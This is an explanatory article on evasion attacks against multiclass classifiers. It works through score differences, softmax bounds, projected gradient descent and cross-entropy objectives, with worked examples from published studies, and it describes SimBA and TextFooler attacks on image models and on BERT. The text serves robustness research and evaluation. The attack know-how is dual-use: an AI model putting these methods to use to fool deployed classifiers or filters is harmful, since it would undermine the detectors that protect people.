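# Evasion attacks on multiclass classifiers: why lowering the top class score may not change the label

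## How a multiclass classifier chooses a label and how an evasion attack uses its scores

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an email, a file or a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A binary classifier has two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, and a multiclass classifier has three or more, such as the ten digits. Since about 2004 researchers have shown that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a trained classifier choose the wrong class, first with spam filters and later with malware detectors and image recognisers. Many of these attacks rely on the scores from which the classifier derives its label, and the attacker has to decide which scores to raise or lower. The choice is fairly obvious with two classes but not with more, and researchers have defended several different answers.

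### Scores and labels

For an input x, a multiclass classifier computes one class score per class, written f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. The class with the highest score, called the top class, becomes the label. Every other class is a rival, and the one with the second-highest score is the strongest rival.

Suppose a digit recogniser gives an image a score of 2.0 for "3", 1.4 for "8" and −0.5 for "5", with the other digits lower still. It labels the image "3" because that class has the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so the label would stay the same if every score fell by one or doubled. The top class's lead over a rival can be measured as a difference or a ratio. The score difference is the top class score minus the rival's score, here 0.6 against "8", and the label changes once this difference falls below zero for any rival. The score ratio is the top class score divided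 by the rival's score, here about 1.43. If both scores are positive, the rival overtakes once the ratio falls below one.

*Multiclass Classification*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Rifkin, 2006), describes one-vs-all classification. The developer picks a good method for building binary classifiers, then trains one classifier for each class, with examples of that class as positives and all other examples as negatives. A new input gets the label of the classifier that returns the highest output, or score. A common choice is the support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between positive and negative examples. Its output is above zero on one side of the boundary and below zero on the other.

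Nothing in this procedure ties one scorer's output to another's. The scores need not sum to a fixed total, they may run on different scales, and they can all be negative at once. According to Rifkin, the last case arises where no class has a probability above one half, because every SVM in the set then tends towards an output of −1, given unlimited data. Rifkin and Klautau (2004), in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification*, nevertheless argued from experiments and a literature review that the scheme is as accurate as any other approach, provided the underlying binary classifiers are well tuned. It is also convenient where classes arrive over time. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) describes its use in the iCub, a humanoid robot that learns new objects from a human teacher. A fixed deep network turns each image into 4,096 numbers, and a set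 of one-vs-all linear scorers, which take little computation to retrain, picks the object.

Most neural networks produce their scores differently. The last layer yields one raw score per class, the logit zₖ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one, so when the top class loses probability, the other classes together gain the same amount. The formula doesn't determine which of them gains. The probabilities also don't determine the logits uniquely, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training usually lowers the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. An attacker can instead raise it by changing the input.

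### Attacks, budgets and measures of success

An evasion attack alters an input at test time, after training, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. The current taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes untargeted from targeted attacks. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, as when a spammer wants a message classified as anything but spam. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, for example to make a face recogniser identify them as a particular colleague.

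The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks has no use with two classes, because there is only one wrong answer. Researchers were late to settle on terms for it. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced "error-specific" and "error-generic" because misclassification in a multiclass problem "does not have a unique meaning". Some papers on SVM security, including *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017), call a targeted attack a "mimicry attack".

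An attacker with no limits could replace the input entirely, so researchers set a budget, which is the largest change allowed, as measured by a norm. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all features (for an image, the pixels). The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ norm is the single largest change. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its founders, an L1 budget leads to large changes in a few pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise, whereas L2 and L∞ budgets lead to slight changes everywhere. An attack can also face several limits at once. In one set of trials, Han and Rubinstein required the total change to a handwritten digit to stay below 39.2 and the change to any one pixel below 0.3, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

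Within these limits, an attacker may look for the smallest change that alters the label, or may use the largest change allowed to make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong label. Biggio and Roli hold that finding the smallest change is a good way to study a classifier's sensitivity but a poor way to assess its security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary. They recommend plotting accuracy as the allowed change grows, since the classifier that is more accurate on unaltered inputs can be less accurate under attack.

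Two figures summarise an attack at a given budget. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose label changes. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. If the attacker starts only from correctly classified inputs, each figure can be calculated from the other and the classifier's ordinary accuracy. For example, if a classifier has 95% ordinary accuracy and the attack changes the label of 40% of the correctly classified inputs, robust accuracy is 57%. Both figures depend on the attacker's skill as well as the classifier. A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high, and NIST observes that the field has a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones.

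### Following the gradient

To raise or lower a score efficiently, the attacker computes its gradient with respect to the input. The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each feature alone increases slightly. Of all small steps of a given L2 length, a step along the gradient raises the score most, and a step in the opposite direction lowers it most. The attacker follows the gradient of a chosen quantity, called the objective, which may be one class score, a difference or ratio of scores, or the cross-entropy.

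Repeated steps soon leave the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by moving the input back after each step to the nearest point that the budget allows. For an objective J that the attacker wants to lower, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − η ∇J(xₜ) )

where xₜ is the input after t steps, η is the step size, ∇J is the gradient of the objective and Π is the return to the allowed region. Under an L∞ budget that return is just a matter of clipping each pixel. If the objective is something to raise, the minus sign becomes a plus.

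*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD on the cross-entropy a standard test, in a variant that uses only the sign of each gradient component. For several images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and found that the final cross-entropy values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients of the loss would do much better. This finding concerns how high PGD can push the cross-entropy, and does not establish whether a different objective would change more labels. The paper also used PGD for defence through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct label for each altered input. The best networks trained this way in 2017 kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits)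 and 46% on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) against the strongest attacks tested in the paper.

All of this assumes the attacker can compute the gradient. An attacker who knows the trained model can compute it directly. One who doesn't can train a substitute model on similar data, attack the substitute, and try the result on the real system.

### Two classes and one score

The simplest gradient attack, plain descent, lowers the top class score and ignores every other score. It comes from computer security, where the typical classifier has two classes, malicious and legitimate. Biggio and Roli recount that a 2013 result on malicious PDF files prompted it. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for such files and reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files they tried against a nonlinear SVM. They suspected that the strategy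 rarely worked because the nonlinear transformation inside the SVM was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli thought it rarely worked because it was suited to linear classifiers, and that an attacker didn't need to invert the transformation because the gradient already shows which features to change.

The result was Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013 and counts Šrndić and Laskov among its co-authors. Its classifier has a single score g(x). If g is below zero the label is "legitimate", otherwise "malicious". The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and solves

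minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max the budget. Getting g just below zero would be enough to evade, but the defender could undo that by shifting the threshold a little, so the attacker pushes g as low as the budget permits. The algorithm takes a step of fixed length against the gradient, projects back if the step has left the budget, and stops when progress stalls.

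In a first demonstration, the attack altered a handwritten "3" until a linear SVM, trained on 100 images of the two digits, labelled it "7". The altered image only weakly resembled a 7. The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each represented by its counts of about a hundred keywords. Since deleting content can corrupt a PDF, the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the most useful keyword until its count reached the maximum allowed, then moved on to the next.

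The detector can be written as a multiclass classifier with two classes, where the malicious class has the score f₁ = g and the legitimate class has the score f₂ = −g. Choosing the class with the highest score gives the same label as the detector, because f₁ exceeds f₂ exactly when g is above zero. Lowering f₁ is the right aim for an attack here because it raises f₂ by the same amount. If f₁ falls from 0.8 to 0.3, f₂ rises from −0.8 to −0.3. The gradients are exact opposites, so the steepest way down for f₁ is the steepest way up for f₂. The score difference, f₁ − f₂, equals 2g, and its gradient points the same way as that of f₁ at twice the length, so an attack that minimised the difference would take the same path. The ratio f₁/f₂ is useless for the attack because it equals −1 wherever g isn't zero and so has no slope to follow. Han and Rubinstein therefore exclude the two-class case from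 the ratio method they propose.

One-vs-all scorers also have this symmetry when there are only two classes. The two scorers are trained on the same data with the labels swapped, so if they are SVMs, the second score is the first with its sign reversed. Softmax probabilities have a similar property, since p₂ = 1 − p₁. The network's logits don't, so even with two classes, lowering one logit doesn't guarantee that the other rises.

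Plain descent could fail even with only two classes. Biggio and colleagues found neural networks much harder to evade than SVMs, because the network's score was almost flat far from the boundary and the descent stopped after a few steps. To fix this, they added a second term to the objective, which drew the input towards regions where legitimate files are common. (They called this term "mimicry", in a sense unrelated to targeted attacks.) Lowering g was still the right aim when plain descent failed, because any file with g below zero would have evaded the detector, but the search stopped before it reached such a file.

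### More than two classes

Attacks on multiclass classifiers had begun slightly earlier, without using scores. In *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* (2012), Xiao, Stibor and Eckert considered an attacker who can submit inputs and see only the resulting labels. Their classifier gives an input x the score wₖ·x + bₖ for each class k, where wₖ is a list of weights and bₖ is a constant, and chooses the class with the highest score. An input therefore belongs to class k when (wₖ − wⱼ)·x ≥ bⱼ − bₖ for every other class j. Each condition compares two scores and sets a flat boundary in the space of inputs. Together, the conditions for a class define a convex region.

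For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the smallest change, measured by a weighted L1 norm, that moves the input into that class's region. The algorithm of Xiao and colleagues changes one feature at a time and uses binary search to approach the boundary. They tested it on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics, disguising posts from a for-sale group as each of the other 19, and on a face recogniser with ten people. Within 10,000 queries, the changes it found were on average 79% larger than the true minimum for the posts and 51% larger for the faces. They left classifiers with curved boundaries to future work.

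This attacker works towards each wrong class separately and sees only labels, so it doesn't need to choose a score to lower. That choice arises when the gradient attack is extended from two classes to many. Melis and colleagues, extending it for the iCub, replaced the single score with a difference between scores. In the same year, Han and Rubinstein treated descent on the current class's score as the leading method and tested it on one-vs-all SVMs. With two classes, these attacks would have been the same. With three softmax probabilities, the probability that the top class loses may be split between two rivals. Three separately trained scorers have no fixed total, so f₂ and f₃ may rise, stay the same or fall as f₁ falls. An attacker who follows only the gradient that lowers f₁ may therefore fail to bring either rival above it.

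## Why the label can stay the same while the top score falls

A fall in the top class score changes the label only if another class ends up with a higher score. All the scores depend on the same input features, so a change that lowers one often lowers others. For example, a handwritten "3" and an "8" both have two curves on the right-hand side. An attacker who fades those curves makes the image look less like a "3", but also less like an "8". Researchers agree on this arithmetic but disagree about how often it matters and how an attacker should respond.

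### How one step changes the gap

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, with scores wₖ·x + bₖ, because the gradient of each score is just its list of weights wₖ. One step of plain descent with step size η subtracts η w_top from the input, where w_top holds the top class's weights. The top class score then falls by η‖w_top‖², where ‖w_top‖ is the L2 length of w_top, and the score of rival j falls by η(w_top·wⱼ). The score difference, or gap, changes by

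−η (‖w_top‖² − w_top·wⱼ)

so it narrows only if the dot product w_top·wⱼ is smaller than ‖w_top‖². The dot product multiplies matching weights and adds up the results, which makes it large when two classes rely on the same features. If it is negative, the rival's score rises as the top score falls. The two-class detector is the extreme case, with wⱼ = −w_top. If the dot product is positive but smaller than ‖w_top‖², the rival's score falls too, but more slowly. If it is larger than ‖w_top‖², the rival's score falls faster than the top score, and every step leaves the top class further ahead.

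If w_top = (1, 0) and wⱼ = (2, 1), with no constants, the input (3, −4) scores 3 for the top class and 2 for the rival. The dot product w_top · wⱼ is 2, which is larger than ‖w_top‖² = 1, so plain descent should widen the gap. A step of length one moves the input to (2, −4), where the top class scores 2 and the rival 0, so the top class's lead has doubled. Moving in the opposite direction to (4.5, −4) raises the top score to 4.5 but changes the label, because the rival's score rises to 5.

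The dot product of w_top and wⱼ equals ‖w_top‖ ‖wⱼ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors, so the gap between the two scores narrows only if ‖wⱼ‖ cos θ is smaller than ‖w_top‖. If all the classes have weight vectors of the same length, plain descent on the top score narrows the gap to every rival whose weights aren't identical to the top class's. The gap can grow only if a rival's weight vector is longer, which makes its score more sensitive to the input, and points in roughly the same direction as the top class's.

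An attacker who lowers the top class's probability rather than its raw score avoids this particular trap. Suppose the scores in the example are the logits of a two-class network. Softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.73 before the step and 0.88 after it, so the gradient of the probability would have sent the attacker in the opposite direction. In general, softmax gives the top class the probability

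p_top = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z_top))

where the sum runs over the rivals. Only the gaps appear in this formula, so the probability can't fall unless at least one gap narrows.

Most classifiers aren't linear, but over a short enough step they behave almost as if they were, so the same condition holds, for that step only, with gradients in place of weights. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one feature and two logits. The input starts at 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. A small move to the right lowers both logits, the correct class's faster, so the gap narrows at first, but the label is still correct at +2. A move to the left raises both logits at first, but the rival overtakes the correct class in that direction. Ma and colleagues found a similar case in a real network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs.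 For one test image, moving in the direction that lowers the correct class's logit left the gap almost unchanged, while an attack that raised that logit could succeed.

### A gap that narrows but doesn't close

Plain descent can also fail when every step narrows the gap. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, constructed a small example in which the attacker pushes the top class as low as the budget allows and misses a label change that the same budget would have paid for. The input has two features, and the three class scores are

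f₁ = −x₂, f₂ = −x₁, f₃ = x₁

The attacker starts at (0, −1), where the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and may move the input by an L2 distance of up to 0.8.

The score of class 1 depends only on x₂, and the scores of the other classes depend only on x₁. Both dot products are therefore zero, and plain descent lowers f₁ without changing the other scores. The attacker raises x₂ until the budget runs out at (0, −0.2), where class 1 still leads by 0.2. A diagonal step of the same length lowers f₁ less but also raises f₃, which changes the label to class 3.

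| Point | Class scores | Probability of class 1 | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Straight step, (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Diagonal step, (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 3 |

Class 1 has both a higher score and a higher probability at the successful point than at the failed one. An attacker who chose the point with the lower score or the lower probability would therefore keep the failed one.

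Softmax doesn't help here, because the straight step is also the exact maximiser of cross-entropy. If the attacker moves the input sideways by a and upwards by u, the cross-entropy is

ln(1 + (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ) e^(u−1))

The term in brackets, eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ, adds the two rivals together. A sideways move raises one rival and lowers the other, so their total hardly changes at first, but the move leaves less of the budget for u. Robey and colleagues read the maximum off a graph, and a derivative confirms it. Along the edge of the budget, moving sideways raises the logarithm of the rivals' total at the rate tanh(a), which is never more than a, and reduces u at a rate of at least a/0.8. The loss is always greater than the gain, so the best choice is a = 0.

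The gap between classes 1 and 3 starts at 1 and shrinks by √2 for each unit of diagonal movement, so a diagonal step can change the label once the budget exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71. The straight step needs a budget above 1. The same failure occurs at every budget between these values, where some point within the budget changes the label but the point with the highest cross-entropy doesn't. More restarts or smaller steps would only bring the attacker closer to that point.

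Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, illustrate the problem with a graph that has the true class's probability on the horizontal axis and one rival's on the vertical axis. The inputs within the budget fill a region of the graph, and those above the diagonal get the wrong label. An attacker who raises cross-entropy seeks the leftmost point of the region, which may lie below the diagonal. In their three-class example, the leftmost point is (0.38, 0.31), which keeps the correct label, although the region also contains a misclassified point at (0.40, 0.45).

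### What softmax guarantees

Because probabilities sum to one, the true class's probability is sometimes enough to determine whether the label has changed. If it is above 1/2, the other classes share less than 1/2, so none can have a higher probability and the label hasn't changed. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the other K − 1 classes have an average probability above 1/K, so at least one of them has a higher probability than the true class and the label has changed.

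When the true class has a probability p between 1/K and 1/2, the label can stay or change, depending on how the other classes share the remaining 1 − p. If they share it equally, each has (1 − p)/(K − 1), which is less than p, so the label stays. If one class has all of it, that class has a probability of 1 − p, which is more than p, so the label changes. With two classes, both bounds equal 1/2, so there is no such range. With three, the range runs from 0.33 to 0.5 and includes both end points of the example above.

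The label can't have changed while the cross-entropy is below ln 2, or 0.69, and must have changed once it exceeds ln K, where K is the number of classes. For 10 classes ln K is 2.30, and for 1,000 classes it is 6.91. An attacker on a 1,000-class network may therefore have cut the true class's probability to 0.2% without changing the label.

In a real network, an attack can fail even when it lowers the true class's probability further than a successful attack does. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within an L∞ budget of 8/255. In the failed version, the true class had a probability of 30.25% and its strongest rival 20.24%, while the other eight classes shared the remaining half. In the successful version, the true class had 34.74%, but one rival had 57.45% and the other eight shared less than 8%.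 The failed version also had a lower true-class logit (1.44 against 2.86) and a higher cross-entropy (1.196 against 1.057), so an attacker using any of these three measures to choose between the two would have chosen the failed one.

In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later mapped six images by applying many random changes within the budget and plotting the results on a plane. For three images, the true class had its lowest probability in the same region where it had the smallest lead or had fallen furthest behind. For the other three, these regions were in different places. The six images illustrate both patterns but aren't an estimate of how often each occurs.

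With more classes, the uncertain range widens and the lost probability can scatter among more rivals. Tariolle and Yger (2026) call this scattering "class drift" in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. They studied attackers who can see the probabilities but not the gradient, and who try small changes to ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 classes. In one experiment on a standard network, they attacked each image twice, first by only lowering the true class's probability and then by aiming at the wrong class that the first attack would eventually reach. After 500 rounds, the two changes to the image were on average about 80 degrees apart, so most of the first attack's change was in directions of little use for reaching that class. Tariolle and Yger expect less drift with fewer classes but tested only ImageNet.

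### Raising an upper bound

Robey and colleagues take the scattering to its limit in a second example. Assume the first class is the true one, let δ be a very small number, and suppose the attacker can reach two points with these probabilities:

A = (1/K + δ, 1/K − δ, 1/K, …, 1/K)

B = (1/2 − δ, 1/2 + δ, 0, …, 0)

Point A barely keeps the correct label, and point B has the wrong one. The cross-entropy is close to ln K at A, which grows without limit as the number of classes K increases, and close to ln 2 at B. With 1,000 classes and δ = 0.0001, the values are 6.81 and 0.69. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will therefore choose A and fail to change the label. The example shows how badly cross-entropy can rank two points, but not that an attacker would ever face this choice with a trained network.

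Robey and colleagues attribute such cases to a general mistake in how attackers choose their loss. The classification error is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Because it jumps between these values, it has no useful gradient, so developers train networks on a smooth loss that is never smaller than the error. Minimising this upper bound also lowers the error. Attackers adopted the same loss and maximised it, but the error can stay at zero however high the bound goes. Robey and colleagues conclude that attackers and developers need different objectives, and they propose an attack that targets each rival class separately.

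The argument is right about upper bounds in general but slightly too strong for cross-entropy. With K classes, a correctly classified input can't have a cross-entropy above ln K, so an attacker who pushes it past that value is certain to have succeeded. The attacker lacks this guarantee only below ln K, which with 10 classes means that the true class keeps more than a tenth of the probability. (Strictly, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error only after division by ln 2, because a misclassified input can have a cross-entropy as low as ln 2, or about 0.69.)

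The overlap between right and wrong labels also matters when a developer uses cross-entropy to compare two classifiers. Suppose that, after the worst possible attack on each input, one ten-class network always gives the true class 0.15 and each rival about 0.094. Its robust accuracy is 100%, and its cross-entropy is 1.90. A second network gives the true class 0.45 and one rival 0.55. Its robust accuracy is zero, but its lower cross-entropy of 0.80 makes it look safer. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that reversals this extreme are possible at every attack budget above zero, and reports pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and classification error rank in opposite orders. The theorem also covers the score difference, since an average that includes the size of each margin can hide how often the label is wrong. The problem does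 not arise when attacking a single input, where only the sign of the score difference matters.

### Separate scorers have no such thresholds

The bounds of 1/2 and 1/K hold only because softmax probabilities sum to one, which one-vs-all scores generally don't. Unlike in the two-class PDF detector, the label also doesn't have to change when the top score crosses zero, the boundary for that class's own scorer. If the top score drops from 0.5 to −0.5 and every other class scores −0.9, the label stays the same.

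Scores that look like probabilities can behave the same way. Many one-vs-all networks pass each raw score through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives an example in which three such values are 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69, which add up to 2.19. An attacker who lowers only the top value, to 0.72, changes the label even though 0.72 is still well above 1/2. The top class can also keep the label with a value far below the lower bound of 1/3, as it does when the values are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01.

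Some developers want all of a classifier's scores to be able to fall together. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) explains that one-vs-all training gives a network a natural way to express "none of the above", which is useful when an input belongs to no known class. The same property can make plain descent fail. If the attacker moves an image into a region that resembles none of the training classes, the top score can fall a long way while the rivals' scores fall with it. Han and Rubinstein describe this failure for one-vs-all SVMs with Gaussian kernels, whose scores depend on closeness to training examples. An input can become less like its current class without becoming more like another, so descent can lower the two highest scores together and never swap their order.

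Better training or later normalization can make the scores sum to one again. According to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*, a sufficiently flexible one-vs-all network would match the true class probabilities, which sum to one, if its training reached the ideal result, but its scores needn't sum to one before then. The one-vs-rest classifier in *multiclass.py*, part of the Python library scikit-learn, returns probabilities that sum to one when each input has a single label. For example, dividing the three sigmoid values by their total gives about 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and the two bounds then apply to these shares.

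Plain descent lowers the top class's raw score, but that class's share of the total can still rise. If the attacker brings the top score down from 0.77 to 0.60 and both rivals drop to 0.40, the top class's share rises from 35% to 43%.

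## The case for lowering only the top score

An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any other class outscores the top class. The simplest approach is therefore to lower the top class score without choosing which class replaces it. The attacker needs only one output from the classifier and doesn't have to guess which other class is easiest to reach. That guess can be wrong, because the attack budget may be too small to reach the class that starts in second place but large enough to reach a lower-scoring one.

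Lowering only the top score is easiest to justify when that score is a softmax probability, because lowering it far enough always changes the label. Lowering a raw score does not guarantee a new label, and the approach has worked least well against classifiers that choose the label by comparing separately trained raw scores.

### How cross-entropy treats the rivals

Raising cross-entropy is the same task as lowering the true class's probability. The attacker seems to ignore the rivals, but they appear once the objective is written in logits:

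CE = −z_top + ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The sum runs over all classes. The gradient of the second term is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by probability. Combining the two terms gives a formula that appears in Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*:

∇CE = −(1 − p_top) ∇z_top + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ

Here the sum runs over the rivals only. The first term pushes the top logit down, and the second pushes each rival's logit up in proportion to its probability. Since the rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_top, the formula can be rearranged as

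∇CE = Σⱼ pⱼ ∇(zⱼ − z_top)

An attacker who raises cross-entropy therefore acts on all the score differences at once, but mostly on those with the most likely rival classes. In the digit recogniser, logits of 2.0 for "3", 1.4 for "8" and −0.5 for "5" give probabilities of 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05 if the other digits are ignored. The push towards "8" then has almost seven times the weight of the push towards "5", and this ratio grows if "8" gains on "5".

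Following the cross-entropy gradient does more than lower the top logit. In the linear example where plain descent on the top logit doubled the top class's lead, the cross-entropy gradient is 0.27 × (1, 1), which is the right direction. In the three-class example from Robey and colleagues, however, the two rivals' terms in the gradient cancel at the start, leaving only the term that lowers class 1's score.

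When one rival class has most of the remaining probability, cross-entropy and the score difference are almost the same objective. If d is the top class's score minus its strongest rival's and K is the number of classes, cross-entropy lies between ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) and ln(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵈ). When the other rivals have negligible probability, it is close to the lower bound, which depends only on d.

Practical experience partly supports this. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) remark that on most models cross-entropy and the score difference from the strongest rival "tend to perform equally well", with the difference slightly better in some cases. They give no figures for this, and they usually start with the difference when tuning an attack. Croce and Hein found only small gaps between objectives on networks trained to resist L2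 attacks. Under L∞ budgets, however, cross-entropy was weaker on average, partly because its gradient can vanish when the top class has nearly all the probability.

### Attacks that use one probability

Lowering a single probability is particularly convenient for an attacker who can't compute gradients and has to rely on the classifier's outputs. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which takes fewer than 20 lines of code. SimBA picks a random direction, such as one colour of one pixel, and changes the image by a small step in that direction. If the true class's probability falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. It stops when the label changes.

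Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on an ordinary 1,000-class network using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It changed the label of 98.6% of the photographs, with an average of 1,665 queries. Of the earlier score-based attacks in their comparison, the one that used the fewest queries averaged 5,251 and succeeded on 80.5%. These attacks search in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. A 1,000-class network can keep its label over a wide range of probabilities, but SimBA's results show that this rarely protected the network tested. However, the network had no special defence, and SimBA could make up to 10,000 changes to each image. Tariolle and Yger's work on class drift suggests that following the true class's probability can also waste queries.

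Sometimes the attacker can't see every rival's score. Google's image-labelling service, Cloud Vision, returned only a short list of concepts with a confidence for each. Guo and colleagues took the three highest-ranked concepts for an image and used SimBA to lower whichever of them had the highest confidence, until all three were gone from the top of the list. This worked within 5,000 queries on about 70% of 50 images. An attacker trying to raise a particular rival's score could not have tracked it unless that rival was already on the list.

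SimBA is still used. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes it among its attacks and describes the same rule of keeping the direction that reduces the true class's probability.

Attacks on text classifiers often work in a similar way, but they replace words instead of changing pixels. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, which first ranks the words in a text by how far deleting each one lowers the true label's score. If a deletion changes the label, the ranking also counts the new label's gain. Starting with the top-ranked word, TextFooler then considers up to 50 synonyms and discards any that change the part of speech or alter the sentence's meaning too much. If any of the remaining synonyms change the label, it picks the one among them that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise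 it picks the synonym that leaves the true label with the lowest score and goes on to the next word.

Because TextFooler checks whether each synonym changes the label, it never passes over one that does because another gives the true label a lower score. Ranking by probability alone would cause that mistake, among others. TextFooler can still choose a poor word early and miss a successful combination later.

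Most of the classification datasets that Jin and colleagues used have two classes, where lowering one probability necessarily raises the other. The exception is AG News, a set of news stories divided into four topics. On AG News, TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 94.2% to 12.5% by changing 22% of the words on average. The accuracy of a simpler convolutional network fell from 91.5% to 1.5%. However, the probability lost by the top class can spread to only three other classes in AG News, compared with 999 in ImageNet.

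TextAttack, a software library for testing language models, uses the same objective. Its untargeted goal scores each altered text as one minus the correct label's score, with no term for any other label. According to TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use*, 15 of the 16 ready-made attacks on text classifiers support an untargeted goal, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger and BAE. Researchers still use these attacks as benchmarks. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) tested models with TextFooler, ranking words only by the drop in the true label's score, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compared its new attack with BAE.

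### Lowering the top logit alone

Softmax helps all of these attacks when it supplies the probabilities. Lowering the top logit and ignoring the others is a harder test of the view, and few experiments compare this directly with other objectives. Van Spengler, Zahálka and Mettes (2024) make the comparison in *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks*, a study of networks that use curved geometry instead of the usual flat geometry. They generated points from four classes on a disk and trained a simple classifier, which labelled 86.7% of the test points correctly. Each attack then took a single step with one of four objectives: raising cross-entropy, lowering the highest logit, raising the second-highest, or raising the lowest.

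Raising cross-entropy reduced accuracy the most. Lowering the top logit came second, ahead of raising only the strongest rival's logit. The set-up probably favoured lowering the top logit, because each logit was the input's distance from a boundary. All four logits should therefore change at similar rates, so a rival's logit is unlikely to fall faster than the top one. Van Spengler and colleagues warn that the results are highly sensitive to the data and the model's parameters, and they didn't test the score difference in this experiment.

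### Plain descent against Gaussian kernels

The view does worst in the experiments of Han and Rubinstein, who used plain descent against SVMs with Gaussian kernels. Such a machine scores an input by its closeness to selected training examples, called support vectors:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Each support vector xᵢ has a positive weight αᵢ and a sign yᵢ, which is +1 if the vector belongs to the scorer's class and −1 otherwise. The term b is a constant. The kernel precision γ determines how quickly a support vector's influence fades with distance. At an L2 distance of 5, a support vector keeps 29% of its full influence if γ is 0.05, but only about four millionths if γ is 0.5.

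Han and Rubinstein counted an attack as successful if the label changed within 30 steps. A higher limit would have raised the success rate but made the changes obvious to a person checking the inputs. The data came from MNIST, USPS (smaller images of digits from envelopes) and Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails with 57 features each. The multiclass tests used one-vs-all machines on the two digit datasets. In this table, each MNIST row covers machines trained on two separate sets of 10,000 images.

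| Data | Machine | Ordinary accuracy | Success rate of plain descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian, γ = 0.05 | 87.2%, 87.7% | 91.8%, 92.8% |
| MNIST | Gaussian, γ = 0.5 | 94.8%, 94.8% | 24.4%, 23.7% |
| MNIST | Linear, wider margin | 89.0%, 89.2% | 100%, 100% |
| MNIST | Linear, narrower margin | 91.4%, 91.7% | 100%, 100% |
| USPS | Gaussian, γ = 0.02 | 89.9% | 89.6% |
| USPS | Gaussian, γ = 0.1 | 92.1% | 38.7% |
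| USPS | Gaussian, γ = 0.5 | 95.0% | 38.2% |

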